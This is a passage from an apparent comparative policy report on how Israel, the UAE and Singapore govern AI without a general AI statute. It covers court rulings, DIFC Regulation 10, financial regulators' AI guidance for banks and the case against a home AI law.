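Judges have also imposed duties on some questions the policy left open. In March 2026, in a case involving the municipality of Ramat Gan, the Supreme Court ruled that public authorities may not delegate their discretion to automated systems when individual rights are at stake. Relying on an AI system's output without human checks can count as negligence or as a flaw in the decision. According to Legal 500, the Court has held that businesses must tell consumers when they are dealing with a chatbot.

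The Ramat Gan ruling concerned a public body, and private companies are not subject to the same administrative law. But the Legal 500 lawyers think the ruling offers guidance by analogy for employers that use AI in hiring. They also advise clients to voluntarily adopt standards similar to those in California or New York City to reduce the risk of claims. Israel has no rule on hiring software, so cautious employers may end up following American standards.

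Members of the Knesset have proposed several AI bills, including some on deepfakes, but none had become law by mid-2026. The same lawyers did not expect a comprehensive statute within the following year, but they did expect regulators to issue more guidance on particular sectors and topics.

### The 2026 strategy and the national plan

In May 2026 the Innovation Authority and the new directorate asked technology companies to comment on a draft AI strategy. According to VC Cafe's *Israel’s 2026 National AI Strategy* (2026), an investor's account, Israel would concentrate on four areas rather than compete with the United States and China in training the largest models: AI applications; supporting chips, networks and software; "physical AI" such as robots; and international alliances. The last area includes access to American chips and a role in writing standards at the OECD, the United Nations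 and ISO, the international standards body. Helping to write those standards may be more useful to an exporter than writing domestic rules, because foreign customers are more likely to require the international standards.

The cabinet approved a broader national programme on 16 June. Israel National News lists the programme's eight key provisions, which include a national quantum computer, workforce training, an AI institute and a target of 100,000 AI processors. None of them concerns regulating AI companies. The programme treats deepfakes as a threat for Israeli technology to counter and leaves AI's effect on jobs to a new body that will develop long-term policy.

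Askal presented the details in August. Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* reports that the directorate had a 2026 budget of NIS 3 billion but did not show how it would divide the money. Some measures were small, such as 30 hours of AI lessons a year for pupils in two school grades and a scheme to bring back 100 scientists, three of whom had agreed to return. The directorate had not decided whether to develop an Israeli language model. Its processor target looked remote, since Israel's only civilian supercomputer had about 4,000 processors.

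Critics who call the plan modest are largely comparing it with earlier promises. A year before, a committee led by Jacob Nagel, a former general, had proposed spending NIS 25 billion over five years, including NIS 18 billion on a supercomputer. Globes counts the August plan as the fourth in seven years and quotes a senior industry source who called it "too little and too late". Others in the industry complained that the directorate was duplicating the Innovation Authority's work on quantum computing.

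The State Comptroller of Israel's earlier audit gives another reason for caution about the budget, as it found that agencies had committed only about 40% of the NIS 550 million approved for the first phase of the government's AI programme by the end of 2023. i24NEWS's *Military use, cyberattacks and political messaging* (2026) describes Israel's approach as a bet on light regulation and heavy investment, though so far Israel has been more consistent about the light regulation.

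The directorate has since carried out one part of the programme, launching the national AI institute in November. The institute will work on nine national challenges, including healthcare, education and an ageing population. According to i24NEWS's *Israel's AI chief* (2026), it aims to implement five projects within a year.

### Military AI and defence exports

The civilian policy does not cover defence. The national programme leaves military AI to the bodies responsible for it, and the 2025 call for sandboxes excluded the Defence Ministry and the police. International humanitarian law and the military's own orders govern how Israeli forces use AI in war. The Defence Export Control Law of 2007 requires companies to have licences from the Defence Ministry to market or export defence equipment and know-how. Separate controls cover civilian goods and technology with potential military uses.

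These controls are binding, unlike most of the civilian guidance. An Israeli company might sell image-recognition software to a foreign retailer without any AI-specific approval at home, but need a licence to sell a military version to a foreign army. Civilian and military institutions are less separate than the rules they follow. The Defence Ministry's research directorate helps run the civilian AI programme, which assigned it the development of a language model in Hebrew and Arabic for public services.

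## How does the UAE govern AI without a general AI law?

In the UAE, the rules for an AI system depend heavily on where the company responsible for it is set up. In most of Dubai, the company must follow federal laws that contain little about AI. In the DIFC, a financial district there, it must also follow Regulation 10, the binding rule on autonomous systems. Neither Singapore nor Israel has a binding AI rule that, like Regulation 10, covers every sector.

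### Federal, emirate and free-zone law

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates. Federal law generally applies in all of them, and each emirate can add rules on matters that the constitution leaves to it. A 2023 Dubai law, for example, requires anyone operating a self-driving vehicle to have a licence from the emirate's transport authority. Abu Dhabi's health department published a policy on AI in healthcare in 2018.

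Most of the country's free zones issue their own business licences but remain under federal civil law. Federal civil and commercial laws do not apply in the two financial free zones, the DIFC and Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), which each have their own laws, courts and data protection regulator. Federal criminal law still applies in both.

In January 2024, Abu Dhabi created its own policy body, the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. The Council sets the emirate's policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment, so it deals more with what Abu Dhabi builds and funds than with how companies use AI.

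### The minister, the Charter and federal law

The UAE has had a minister for AI since October 2017, when it appointed Omar Al Olama to the new post. Its national AI strategy, which runs to 2031, is mostly an economic plan. The target is AED 335 billion (about $91 billion) in extra growth, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026).

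The main federal guidance for companies is the Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence, which the government issued in June 2024. Seven of its 12 principles cover common topics in AI guidance: safety, algorithmic bias, privacy, transparency, human oversight, accountability, and compliance with treaties and laws. The other five are closer to aspirations: stronger ties between humans and machines, technological excellence, commitment to human values, peaceful coexistence with AI, and public awareness. The Charter sets no penalties and assigns no one to check compliance. It also contains far less practical advice than Singapore's frameworks.

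Binding federal law covers some misuses of AI. The 2021 cybercrime law criminalizes using bots to spread false information and altering someone's photograph or recording to defame them. The federal data protection law, from the same year, lets people object to some automated decisions that seriously affect them.

The data protection law has had little practical effect so far. In June 2026 it still lacked implementing regulations, and companies' compliance period begins only when the government issues them. Morgan Lewis adds that the government had not clearly designated an authority to supervise private companies. Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes the UAE Data Office as that authority, with powers to audit and fine companies. The guide seems to describe the law as written, since Morgan Lewis reports that the Data Office never became fully operational.

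On 14 June 2026, the government merged the Data Office, Al Olama's AI office and part of the telecoms regulator into a new Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, with Al Olama as chairman. The Authority can propose legislation and set standards for AI and data. Its compliance role covers federal bodies, according to the official announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*. Morgan Lewis reports that companies expect it to finish the data protection regulations and enforce them. The Authority must also increase the digital economy's contribution to GDP, so, like Singapore's IMDA, it has to promote the technology as well as set rules for it.

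In December 2026, the government issued a decree-law on how federal bodies may use AI. Officials must review any AI-generated decisions, recommendations and procedures, and AI systems may not take over an authority's role or decision-making powers, according to The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026). Israel's Supreme Court had imposed a similar limit on public authorities in March. The decree-law is binding and specific to AI, but it does not regulate private companies.

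Like Singapore, the UAE passes laws against particular harms. A Cabinet resolution of 17 June 2026 bars children under 15 from having personal social media accounts and platforms from using children's data for profiling or behavioural advertising, as Simmons & Simmons' *Data Protection Update* (2026) reports.

### Which systems Regulation 10 covers

Regulation 10 took effect on 1 September 2023 as part of DIFC's *Data Protection Regulations* (2023). It applies to any machine-based system that works with some autonomy, processes personal data and produces output from that data. It also covers the use of personal data to train such systems. It covers a chatbot that handles customers' accounts, for example, but not a system that uses only sensor readings to predict when a lift will break down. Official guidance also excludes software with no autonomy, which only carries out steps humans fixed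 in advance.

One of the notes extends the rule to likenesses. If a system looks or behaves like an identifiable person, as a digital avatar might, using it counts as processing that person's data, even if the resemblance is accidental.

Data protection law usually places responsibility on whoever decides why and how to process the data. That test is hard to apply when a system can set some of its own purposes. Regulation 10 therefore places the main responsibility on the "deployer", the person or company that authorises the system's operation or benefits from it. In its notes, the DIFC compares a deployer to an employer, who can be liable for what an employee does. An "operator", which runs the system on the deployer's behalf, has the narrower duties of a data processor. Developers have few duties, but nobody may offer a non-compliant system for commercial use. The DIFC also expects deployers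 to demand compliance in their contracts with developers.

### Notices, evidence and certification

When someone first uses an application or website that relies on such a system, the deployer or operator must give them a clear notice. It must explain:

- which processing the system can carry out without human direction, and how this affects the user's data protection rights;
- the purposes that humans have set, and the limits within which the system may define others;
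- what output the system produces and how the company uses it;
- the design principles and safeguards built into the system;
- the codes, certifications or principles that its designers followed.

The last item gives soft law some legal force. Regulation 10 lists codes that a company may cite, including the OECD's principles, the American NIST framework for AI risk, and the UAE's non-binding 2021 guidelines for financial institutions. No company has to follow a particular code, but one that falsely claims to follow a code may be engaging in a deceptive practice, and the DIFC's Commissioner of Data Protection can investigate and punish it.

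If someone affected by the system asks, the company must also provide proof that the system prompts human intervention when its processing might be unfair or discriminatory, and an assessment of that risk. The company must keep a register of what it uses the system for, whether the system only makes automated decisions, who else receives the data and where they are. It can redact some of the evidence to protect its intellectual property, but the Commissioner can demand the full version.

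Ordinary systems need no licence. They must follow five design principles (ethics, fairness, transparency, security and accountability) and any certification requirements that the Commissioner sets. The rules are stricter for high-risk processing, which for this purpose means adopting new or different technology that materially increases the risk to people's rights or security, or makes those rights harder to exercise. A company may use a system for such processing only if all four of these conditions hold:

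- The Commissioner has set audit and certification requirements for high-risk systems.
- The system meets them.
- It processes personal data only for purposes that humans have set or approved.
- The deployer or operator has appointed an Autonomous Systems Officer, whose skills and status must be similar to those of a data protection officer.

According to the notes, no company in the DIFC may use a system for high-risk processing until the Commissioner has issued the requirements. A delay in issuing them would therefore keep high-risk systems off the market there, whereas missing regulations in mainland Dubai leave companies largely unsupervised.

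It is not entirely clear how far certification has progressed. In 2024, the Commissioner's office was planning a certification process and an "accelerator" to review a system's built-in privacy protections, according to DIFC's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2024 Entry Form* (2024). The compliance firm Waystone reports in *A Guide to AI Regulation in the DIFC* that the DIFC has since published a certification framework and quietly launched the accelerator. But in January 2026, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) was still expecting further guidance on deploying high-risk systems.

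### Enforcement and the proposed amendments

The Commissioner can inspect a company, order it to change or stop what it is doing, and fine it. A fine starts with a written notice that states the breach and the facts. The company can object, and if the Commissioner confirms the fine, the company has 30 days to apply to the DIFC Courts. Under the 2020 data protection law, fixed fines run up to $100,000, far below the EU AI Act's ceilings, but the Commissioner can also impose a further fine in proportion to the seriousness of the breach.

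People affected by a system can complain to the Commissioner about its results. Since July 2025 they can also sue a company that breaches the data protection law, a right modelled on EU law, according to DLA Piper's *Updates to the DIFC Protection Laws* (2025).

The technology site Noqta reports that the DIFC began full enforcement of Regulation 10 on 1 January 2026, after a transition of more than two years. The regulation contains no grace period, so the regulator would have chosen the later date. Morgan Lewis describes the data protection commissioners in the DIFC and ADGM as active and says they have issued decisions and sanctions, but it does not mention a case about an AI system.

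On 18 June 2026, the DIFC proposed several amendments and gave the public until 18 July to comment. In September, Simmons & Simmons still described them as proposals. Hadef & Partners' *AI and Data Privacy Proposed Changes to the DIFC Data Protection Regulations* sets them out clause by clause. The main changes would:

- add safety to the design principles, including protection from physical harm;
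- require notices that suit physical devices, such as a spoken notice from a voice assistant;
- require an Autonomous Systems Officer to have more technical and regulatory expertise than a typical data protection officer;
- oblige companies that need no such officer to make someone internally responsible for compliance;
- let the Commissioner recognise outside certification schemes under a new Regulation 11.

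For systems with no suitable code or certification to cite, the notice would have to describe their built-in privacy protections, and the Commissioner could ask for an impact assessment or convene a body to audit them.

Regulation 11 could matter most to companies that work in several countries, because a certificate from elsewhere could sometimes replace separate DIFC certification. The DIFC promoted Regulation 10 in its 2024 award entry as a "plug and play" rule that lets companies build on foreign frameworks. Under the current text, a company can cite a foreign framework in its notice but may still need DIFC certification.

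### One recruitment service at two addresses

For example, a recruitment agency with 20 employees might have applicants upload their CVs to its website, where an AI tool ranks the applicants for employers. The agency can open its office in the DIFC or in Business Bay, a neighbouring district under mainland law.

| | In the DIFC | In mainland Dubai |
|---|---|---|
| **Data protection rules** | DIFC law, including Regulation 10 | The federal law of 2021, without its implementing regulations as of June 2026 |
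| **Notice to applicants** | How the AI tool works, its output, safeguards and design codes | General information on how the agency uses their data |
| **Evidence of safeguards against unfair results** | On request | No equivalent specific to AI |
| **High-risk use** | Certification and an Autonomous Systems Officer | No AI certification |
| **Regulator** | Commissioner of Data Protection | None clearly designated for private companies as of June 2026 |
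| **Remedies for applicants** | Complaint to the Commissioner or a claim in the DIFC Courts | A right to object to some automated decisions, but no clear regulator to enforce it |

In the DIFC, the agency must also notify the Commissioner that it processes personal data, which costs $750 at first and $250 a year afterwards. Gathering the evidence is likely to cost more, since the agency needs its software vendor to show how the tool detects possible discrimination and refers the case to a person. A small agency that buys a standard product may have little power to insist on this.

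Whether the tool is high-risk depends partly on what it does. Employers have used ranking software for years, so the agency might argue that it is not adopting new technology in a way that materially increases the risk to applicants. That argument would be harder to make for an AI agent that interviews applicants and rejects some without human review.

Employment laws prohibit discrimination both in the DIFC and across the road from it, and federal criminal law applies in both places. But the DIFC's data protection rules apply based on where the agency operates, so they protect an applicant who lives outside the DIFC, in Business Bay, when she applies through the DIFC office. She would lose that protection if the agency moved its business out of the DIFC.

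### AI in lawmaking

On 14 April 2025, the Cabinet approved a system that uses AI to draft and review laws, and created a Regulatory Intelligence Office to run it. At the launch, the government forecast that the system would speed up lawmaking by "up to 70 percent", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet*.

The government portal UAE Legislation reports that the Cabinet's secretariat has since presented the system to other officials. Most public information about the system's functions still describes plans. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a government white paper proposes that the system find gaps and conflicts between laws, draft new laws within limits set by humans, and track each law's effects. Officials could then adjust a law or issue guidance. *Smart Legislation with Human Oversight* (Al Ahdal, 2025) describes this as a continuous cycle of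 measuring and updating. The office clearly exists, but it is less clear how much federal legislation AI has helped to write.

If the system works, it would ease the pacing problem, which Marchant gives as one reason for using soft law. But drafting causes only part of the delay. The federal data protection law still lacked its regulations 14 months after the Cabinet approved the system, probably because officials also have to decide who will enforce the law and what it should require of companies. IMDA's warning that human approval can become a formality also applies to officials who check draft laws.

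### The state as owner and regulator

The UAE's best-known AI developers belong to the state or depend on its money, mostly from Abu Dhabi. The sovereign wealth fund Mubadala owns shares in G42, the largest AI company. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the president. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which makes the Falcon models, is part of an Abu Dhabi government research council. The state-funded Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) also trains models.

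The people who lead Abu Dhabi's AI developers also make policy. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs the emirate's AI council, whose first members included G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and Faisal Al Bannai, who led the research council behind TII.

Critics argue that such arrangements weaken oversight. A regulator may hesitate to investigate a company whose chairman outranks everyone in the agency. The state also gains when its developers grow, so it loses money and prestige under strict rules. Private competitors may doubt that the regulator will treat them equally. For these reasons, the OECD's guidelines on state-owned companies recommend that governments separate their roles as owner and regulator.

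The UAE's federal structure gives the new AI and Data Authority some formal separation from developers, since the authority is federal and most of the developers belong to Abu Dhabi. The authority may not have much independence in practice, because Abu Dhabi is the richest emirate and its ruler is the federal president.

The opposing argument is that ownership is a means of control, in some ways stronger than regulation. A regulator usually needs legal authority, evidence of a breach and time for appeals. A controlling owner can replace managers, cut a budget or delay a model before anyone is harmed, and can see internal information a regulator might struggle to obtain. The state could therefore restrain the developers it owns without an AI law.

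State ownership works best for governing decisions inside a company, such as whether to release a model. It protects people outside the company less, because an owner does not have to publish its reasons or hear complaints, and may care more about growth or foreign policy than about an applicant whom a model treats unfairly. The state also loses some control when a developer publishes a model's weights, as TII and MBZUAI have done, because others can then run the model on their own computers. Ownership also gives the state no control over foreign companies that sell AI in the UAE.

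Neither argument has been tested much in public. The clearest test would be a regulator's published decision against a state-owned developer, but the White & Case survey had found no enforcement against any AI operator by 2024. G42 and TII have made voluntary safety commitments, and G42 must also meet security conditions that the United States attaches to its supply of advanced chips.

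## When does non-binding guidance bind a bank in practice?

A state can control a developer without an AI law by owning it, and licensing gives the state similar control over a bank. A bank cannot legally operate without its licence, and the regulator that grants the licence continues to inspect the bank. The bank therefore has more reason to follow the regulator's AI guidance than an ordinary software company has to follow IMDA's frameworks.

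### How guidance gains force

The process has four steps:

1. The regulator licenses the bank, which must then meet continuing duties, including a general duty to manage its risks properly.
2. The regulator publishes guidance on what it expects of banks that use AI. The general duty now has a detailed benchmark.
3. Inspectors ask for documents, question managers and compare what the bank does with the guidance.
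4. If they find weak risk management, the regulator can use the powers that banking law already gives it.

A regulator can put pressure on a bank without showing that it broke an AI rule. In its general explanation of its rules, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) states that departing from a guideline is not an offence and carries no civil penalty, but that how well an institution follows guidelines can affect MAS's assessment of its risk. A bank judged riskier can expect closer supervision. MAS can also issue binding instructions and may require a bank to hold more capital.

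MAS can use these powers to restrict a bank's business over poorly managed technology, without a new statute. After repeated failures of DBS's digital services in 2023, MAS barred DBS, Singapore's largest bank, from acquiring new businesses for six months, made it pause non-essential IT changes, and required it to hold extra capital. The case concerned outages rather than AI, and MAS has binding rules on downtime as well as guidelines.

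Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring model from an outside supplier. The model scores applicants on their income, debts and payment history. The bank's software approves high scores and refuses low ones, and a loan officer decides the cases in between. The supplier trained the model mostly on borrowers in another country and treats its inner workings as a trade secret. The supplier has no banking licence, so the bank's regulator has little direct power over it.

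### Singapore's path from principles to expectations

MAS took eight years to move from general principles to detailed expectations. In 2018 it published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT). Under them, a financial firm is accountable for the models it buys as well as those it builds. Customers should be able to ask how a model used their data and request a review of its decision. The principles did not specify how a bank should measure fairness.

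Through the Veritas project, which began in 2019, MAS worked with banks, insurers and technology companies on methods for checking models against the principles. Credit scoring was one of the first cases. A bank might compare how often the model refuses men and women who would have repaid their loans, then decide whether it can justify any difference. The bank in the example could make this comparison from the scores and its own repayment records, without seeing the supplier's code. The comparison would be rough, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Veritas later released its methods as open-source software.

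A third step, Project MindForge, began in mid-2023. According to ISCA, Singapore's professional body for accountants, it aims to strengthen risk management at financial institutions that use AI. Its main product is a toolkit that MAS published on 20 March 2026. Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the rules, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, records that a consortium of 24 organisations, including banks and insurers, helped develop the toolkit. FF News reports that it contains a handbook and case studies, and that the handbook's four sections match those of the guidelines MAS was then drafting. Banks therefore had a manual, partly written by their peers, before MAS had finalised its guidelines.

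MAS proposed the guidelines on 13 November 2025, drawing on a 2024 review of how banks were using AI. Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed rules show MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth* attributes the change of approach to banks' everyday use of generative models and increasingly autonomous systems. The law firm Stephenson Harwood says the draft builds on the FEAT principles and sets more rigorous expectations. The consultation closed on 31 January 2026, and MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October.

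### What the 2026 guidelines require

The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents. They begin with oversight by the board and senior management, who should decide how much AI risk the institution will accept, set policies and make clear who is accountable (Tan, 2026, *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector*). Someone senior at the bank has to answer for the purchased credit model's performance, even though nobody there built it.

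The bank must also know what AI it has. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Singapore* notes that the draft called for an up-to-date inventory. Compiling one can be hard, because a supplier may have built the credit model into a lending package that the bank bought years ago as ordinary software.

The bank next assesses each system's risk. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) lists the draft's three risk factors as impact, complexity and reliance. The credit model would probably score high on all three. It affects whether people can borrow, the bank cannot easily see how it works, and the software acts on most scores without a loan officer. The bank could reduce its reliance on the model by sending more cases to loan officers, but it would lose some of the savings that led it to buy the model.

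The bank should then manage the risk throughout the model's life, from choosing and testing it to monitoring and replacing it. The draft's controls covered fairness, explainability and human oversight, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. In this case the bank would need to test the model on applicants in Singapore, since results from another country may not carry over. It would also need to be able to explain a refusal and to retest the model when the supplier changed it. The final section of the guidelines covers the staff expertise this would require.

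The bank cannot pass these responsibilities to its supplier, because under the final guidelines institutions are accountable for the AI used in their services, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026). The bank therefore needs a contract that gives it test results, notice of changes and help with explanations. A supplier that refuses may lose the sale, so guidance for licensed banks also puts pressure on software companies that no financial regulator licenses. A small bank may have trouble getting these terms from a very large supplier, and would then have to rely on its own tests or buy a different product.

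Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that firms may tailor their approach to their risk profile. A bank can spend far less effort on a tool that summarises meetings than on a credit model.

The clearest change after the consultation concerns timing. MAS had proposed a single transition of 12 months. The final guidelines have two start dates:

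- From 7 October 2027, institutions should meet the expectations on oversight and on risk management systems. The draft placed the inventory and risk assessment in this part.
- By 7 October 2028, they should also meet the expectations on life-cycle controls and on staff and other capabilities.

The bank therefore has a year to find and rank its AI systems, then another year to finish putting controls on them. The final version keeps the draft's four-part structure and its reliance on principles, which Tan says respondents strongly supported. MAS plans to consult the industry again in 2027 on whether AI agents need further guidance in addition to IMDA's general framework for agents.

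Suppose that in late 2028 an inspector asks why the bank refused a group of applicants, and the bank can only forward the supplier's brochure. Departing from the guidelines is not an offence. But the inspector has found that the bank makes lending decisions with a model it does not understand, which is a weakness in risk management under any banking law. MAS could give the bank a deadline to fix the problem and restrict its use of the model if it missed the deadline.

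### The UAE Central Bank's guidance note

The Central Bank of the UAE moved faster, publishing a guidance note on AI and machine learning on 11 February 2026 and announcing it on 23 February. The note covers all financial institutions the Central Bank licenses, including insurers. In its announcement, CBUAE (2026) described the note as a framework for the safe and responsible use of the technology, with an emphasis on protecting consumers.

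The core principles resemble those of MAS. Middle East AI News' *CBUAE issues AI consumer protection guidance for financial sector* lists governance and accountability, fairness and non-discrimination, transparency and explainability, human oversight, and data management and privacy. The note focuses more on the individual customer. According to a summary in RegAlert's *Guidance Note on Consumer Protection and Responsible AI/ML Use* (2026), institutions should disclose their use of AI clearly and let customers opt out of it for high-impact decisions. They should also monitor their systems continuously and manage the risks of outside suppliers.

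For the purchased credit model, the bank would tell applicants that software scores them. A loan decision probably counts as high-impact, so an applicant could ask the bank to decide without the model. The bank would therefore need loan officers who can assess an application from scratch, as well as officers who review borderline scores. It would also have to vet the supplier before signing a contract and keep checking the model for unfair results.

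The note is not legally binding, and the Central Bank phrased it as what institutions "should" do. But much of it is based on rules that do bind them, including the Central Bank's regulations on consumer protection and outsourcing and its standards for managing models. If the bank never checks its supplier, for example, it departs from the note and may also breach the outsourcing regulation. The Central Bank could act on that breach, and could also treat serious neglect of the note as evidence of poor governance, which banking law already covers.

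That makes the note more useful to customers than its legal status suggests. Although the federal data protection law has had little practical effect, a loan applicant in mainland Dubai at least deals with a company that has an active regulator, which the recruitment agency discussed earlier may not have.

The financial free zones license their own financial firms, so a bank in the DIFC answers to the Dubai Financial Services Authority instead of the Central Bank. Its credit model also falls under Regulation 10 if the model works with some autonomy.

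### Israel's report on AI in finance

According to CTech, Israel began by setting up a team at the end of 2022 with members from the ministries of justice and finance, the Competition Authority, the Bank of Israel, and the securities and insurance regulators. The team published an interim report in late 2024 and invited comments. *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Sector* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, describes the aim as flexible, sector-specific regulation.

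The fullest English account of the team's final report is *AI Use in the Financial Sector*, by the Israeli law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande. The team recommended that institutions sort their AI systems into two risk levels, low-to-medium and high, and take stronger measures for the high-risk ones. A bank could decide, within its regulator's guidelines, that a simple tool does not count as AI. MAS takes a slightly different approach, covering all AI but letting institutions do less about minor uses.

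The team distinguished general explanations, which describe how a system works overall, from specific ones, which give the reasons for a particular decision. It recommended requiring specific explanations wherever AI plays a material part in a decision or recommendation. Our example bank would therefore have to explain why its purchased model gave this applicant a low score. To do that, it would need either the supplier's help or a separate method for working out which facts lowered the score.

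For bank credit, the team recommended that banks check before deployment that they can comply with discrimination law, review the training data to ensure that it is relevant and lawful, and assess their suppliers. It also recommended that bank boards oversee the risks. But the team did not require banks to offer a human alternative, and it accepted decisions made entirely by AI. On this point, an applicant in Israel would have less protection than one in the UAE who can opt out.

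Two of the team's concerns go beyond the individual bank. If many banks rely on the same few models, they may make similar decisions, and one failure could affect the whole sector. An inspector who examines each bank separately could miss this risk, because each bank might be managing its own copy of a supplier's model well. Dependence on a few large technology companies could also weaken competition.

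The team's boldest proposal was a new legal basis for training AI on personal data, so that companies would not have to rely on consent. It also wanted to let companies use data they already hold. The supplier could then train its next model on data from the bank's past applicants without asking for their consent again. Guidance cannot permit what a statute prohibits, and Barnea Jaffa Lande points out that the proposal conflicts with the Protection of Privacy Law and may need legislation.

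The report does not bind banks, because its recommendations are mainly for regulators. Israel has the licences, inspectors and powers that the four-step process relies on, but each regulator still has to adopt the recommendations as its own expectations. The law firm expected regulators to turn at least some of the recommendations into binding directives, but it is unclear how far they have done so.

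Banks nevertheless face binding rules on their models. The Bank of Israel's Directive 369 covers model risk, and such supervisory directives have legal force. According to QOSHE's *AI Governance in Israeli Banks* (2026), a reposted commentary, credit and fraud systems still go through a validation process that the central bank updated in August 2024. Validation checks that a model is sound and suits its purpose before the bank relies on it. The commentary contrasts this process with Bank Leumi's September 2025 announcement of a generative AI hub, and argues that such announcements are well ahead of what banks can put into use. If that is right, the older Directive 369 does more to slow a risky credit model than the new report on AI does.

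### The three systems compared

| | Singapore | UAE (Central Bank) | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal status** | Non-binding guidelines that set supervisory expectations | Non-binding note that draws on binding regulations | Recommendations to regulators, alongside a binding directive on model risk |
| **Scope** | All financial institutions and all forms of AI | Institutions licensed by the Central Bank | The financial sector, with specific advice on investment, bank credit and insurance |
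| **Main duties for the purchased credit model** | Board oversight, an inventory entry, a risk assessment, life-cycle controls and responsibility for the supplier's model | Disclosure, fairness checks, human oversight, an opt-out for high-impact decisions and supplier checks | Recommended: a specific explanation, checks for discrimination, data review and supplier assessment. Binding: model validation |
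| **Consequence of falling short** | A worse risk assessment, and possible orders or restrictions under banking law | Closer scrutiny, and penalties where the bank also breaches a binding rule | None under the report itself, but possible action under the directive or existing law |

### Is "voluntary" still the right word?

Trade publications and law firms often describe this guidance as if it were law. Compliance Week's *Singapore regulator tells financial firms to tighten AI oversight* (2026) refers to expectations that firms "must meet" by October 2027. In *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, the law firm Linklaters found the draft less prescriptive than the EU AI Act but said it contained detailed controls that institutions "must adopt". Linklaters expected many institutions to need a major compliance effort.

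Regulators say banks keep a real choice over how to manage AI. Fintech News Singapore's *MAS AI risk management guidelines* reports that when MAS proposed the guidelines, its deputy managing director, Ho Hern Shin, presented them as clear and proportionate expectations that would help institutions use AI. In October 2026 MAS again told institutions to decide for themselves how best to meet the expectations, given the nature and scale of their AI use. Where a statute might require the same test for every credit model, the guidelines let a bank propose a different test and defend it to its inspector.

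In its response of 30 January 2026, ASIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms and banks in Asia, supported the goals of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) but warned of unnecessary burdens and overlap with MAS's existing guidelines on technology risk. A bank could end up documenting the same purchased model twice, once as technology and once as AI. Applying the guidance in proportion to risk reduces the burden only if inspectors accept a bank's judgement that a system poses little risk. A cautious compliance department may document everything anyway, since it cannot know in advance what an inspector will consider sufficient.

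A supervisor's guidelines also raise a constitutional objection, because Parliament does not vote on them and a bank that disagrees has no fine or formal order to challenge in court. The bank may comply simply to keep on good terms with its regulator. MAS published a draft and took comments for more than two months, which partly answers the objection. But consultation gives the industry more of a voice than it gives borrowers, who are less likely to read a paper on risk management.

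Borrowers have a different reason to find the guidance too weak, because a bank owes its compliance to the regulator and an applicant normally cannot sue it for ignoring a guideline. The EU AI Act gives refused borrowers a right to an explanation. A borrower in Singapore depends on the Monetary Authority of Singapore noticing the problem, or on another law that gives her a claim.

AI guidance for banks in Singapore and the UAE is legally voluntary, but calling it that is misleading. Banks can choose how to meet their supervisor's expectations, but would take a considerable risk by ignoring them. "Supervisory expectation", the term MAS uses, is more accurate. In Israel, the report's recommendations are optional for a bank until its regulator adopts them, but the bank must validate its credit models either way.

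How strongly the guidance binds a bank will depend on supervisors' inspections. Inspections have not yet tested Singapore's guidelines, because MAS will not expect institutions to meet any of them until October 2027. Even then, supervisors usually keep findings about individual banks confidential, so a bank could change or withdraw a credit model under supervisory pressure without the public learning why.

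## Why do these states avoid an AI statute when some similar states have one?

Supervisors can press banks to follow AI guidance because banks need a licence to operate. Most firms that build or sell AI need no such licence, so a government usually needs legislation to bind them. Singapore, Israel and the UAE have so far decided against a horizontal AI statute. South Korea and Taiwan, whose economies also depend on exporting technology, have each passed one. Switzerland and New Zealand have not, although Switzerland is drafting binding rules on some of the same problems.

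### The case against a home statute

Officials and lawyers tend to give one or two reasons at a time for avoiding a statute. Together, the reasons form an argument with five premises, each of which faces a serious objection.

1. **The home market is too small to set rules for others.** A foreign developer will redesign its product for the EU's 450 million people, but it may skip a country of six or ten million whose rules are unusual. Against this, a statute is mainly meant to protect people at home, and a small state can do that without influencing anyone abroad. The UAE did not wait for a larger market before it barred children under 15 from having personal social media accounts. A defender of the premise can reply that Australia had already imposed a similar ban, so the platforms knew how to comply. Size is therefore a reason to avoid unusual rules more than a reason to avoid rules.

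2. **Exporters must meet foreign rules anyway.** An Israeli vendor that sells hiring software in the EU has to comply with the AI Act there, and may well sell the same version at home. But the Act protects the applicant in Berlin. An applicant in Tel Aviv may get a better-tested product, yet she cannot complain to an EU authority or demand the explanation that EU law would give her. Her own legislature could add those rights to privacy or employment law without passing an AI statute. That reply is sound as far as it goes, but until the legislature acts, firms that never export face neither set of rules.

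3. **A home statute that differs from foreign ones adds cost.** The natural answer is to copy the EU, which could even save money if the EU then accepted checks carried out at home. Switzerland has an agreement of this kind for industrial products. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025), the AI Act affects 12 of the agreement's 20 product sectors, but the agreement does not cover the Act's requirements. Makers of high-risk products in those sectors will need a second assessment by a body in the EU and a representative there. Copying the Act would not solve this by itself, because the EU must also agree to extend the agreement, which the office thought possible in 2028 at the earliest. A state that copies EU law also has no vote when the EU changes it, as it did in 2026.

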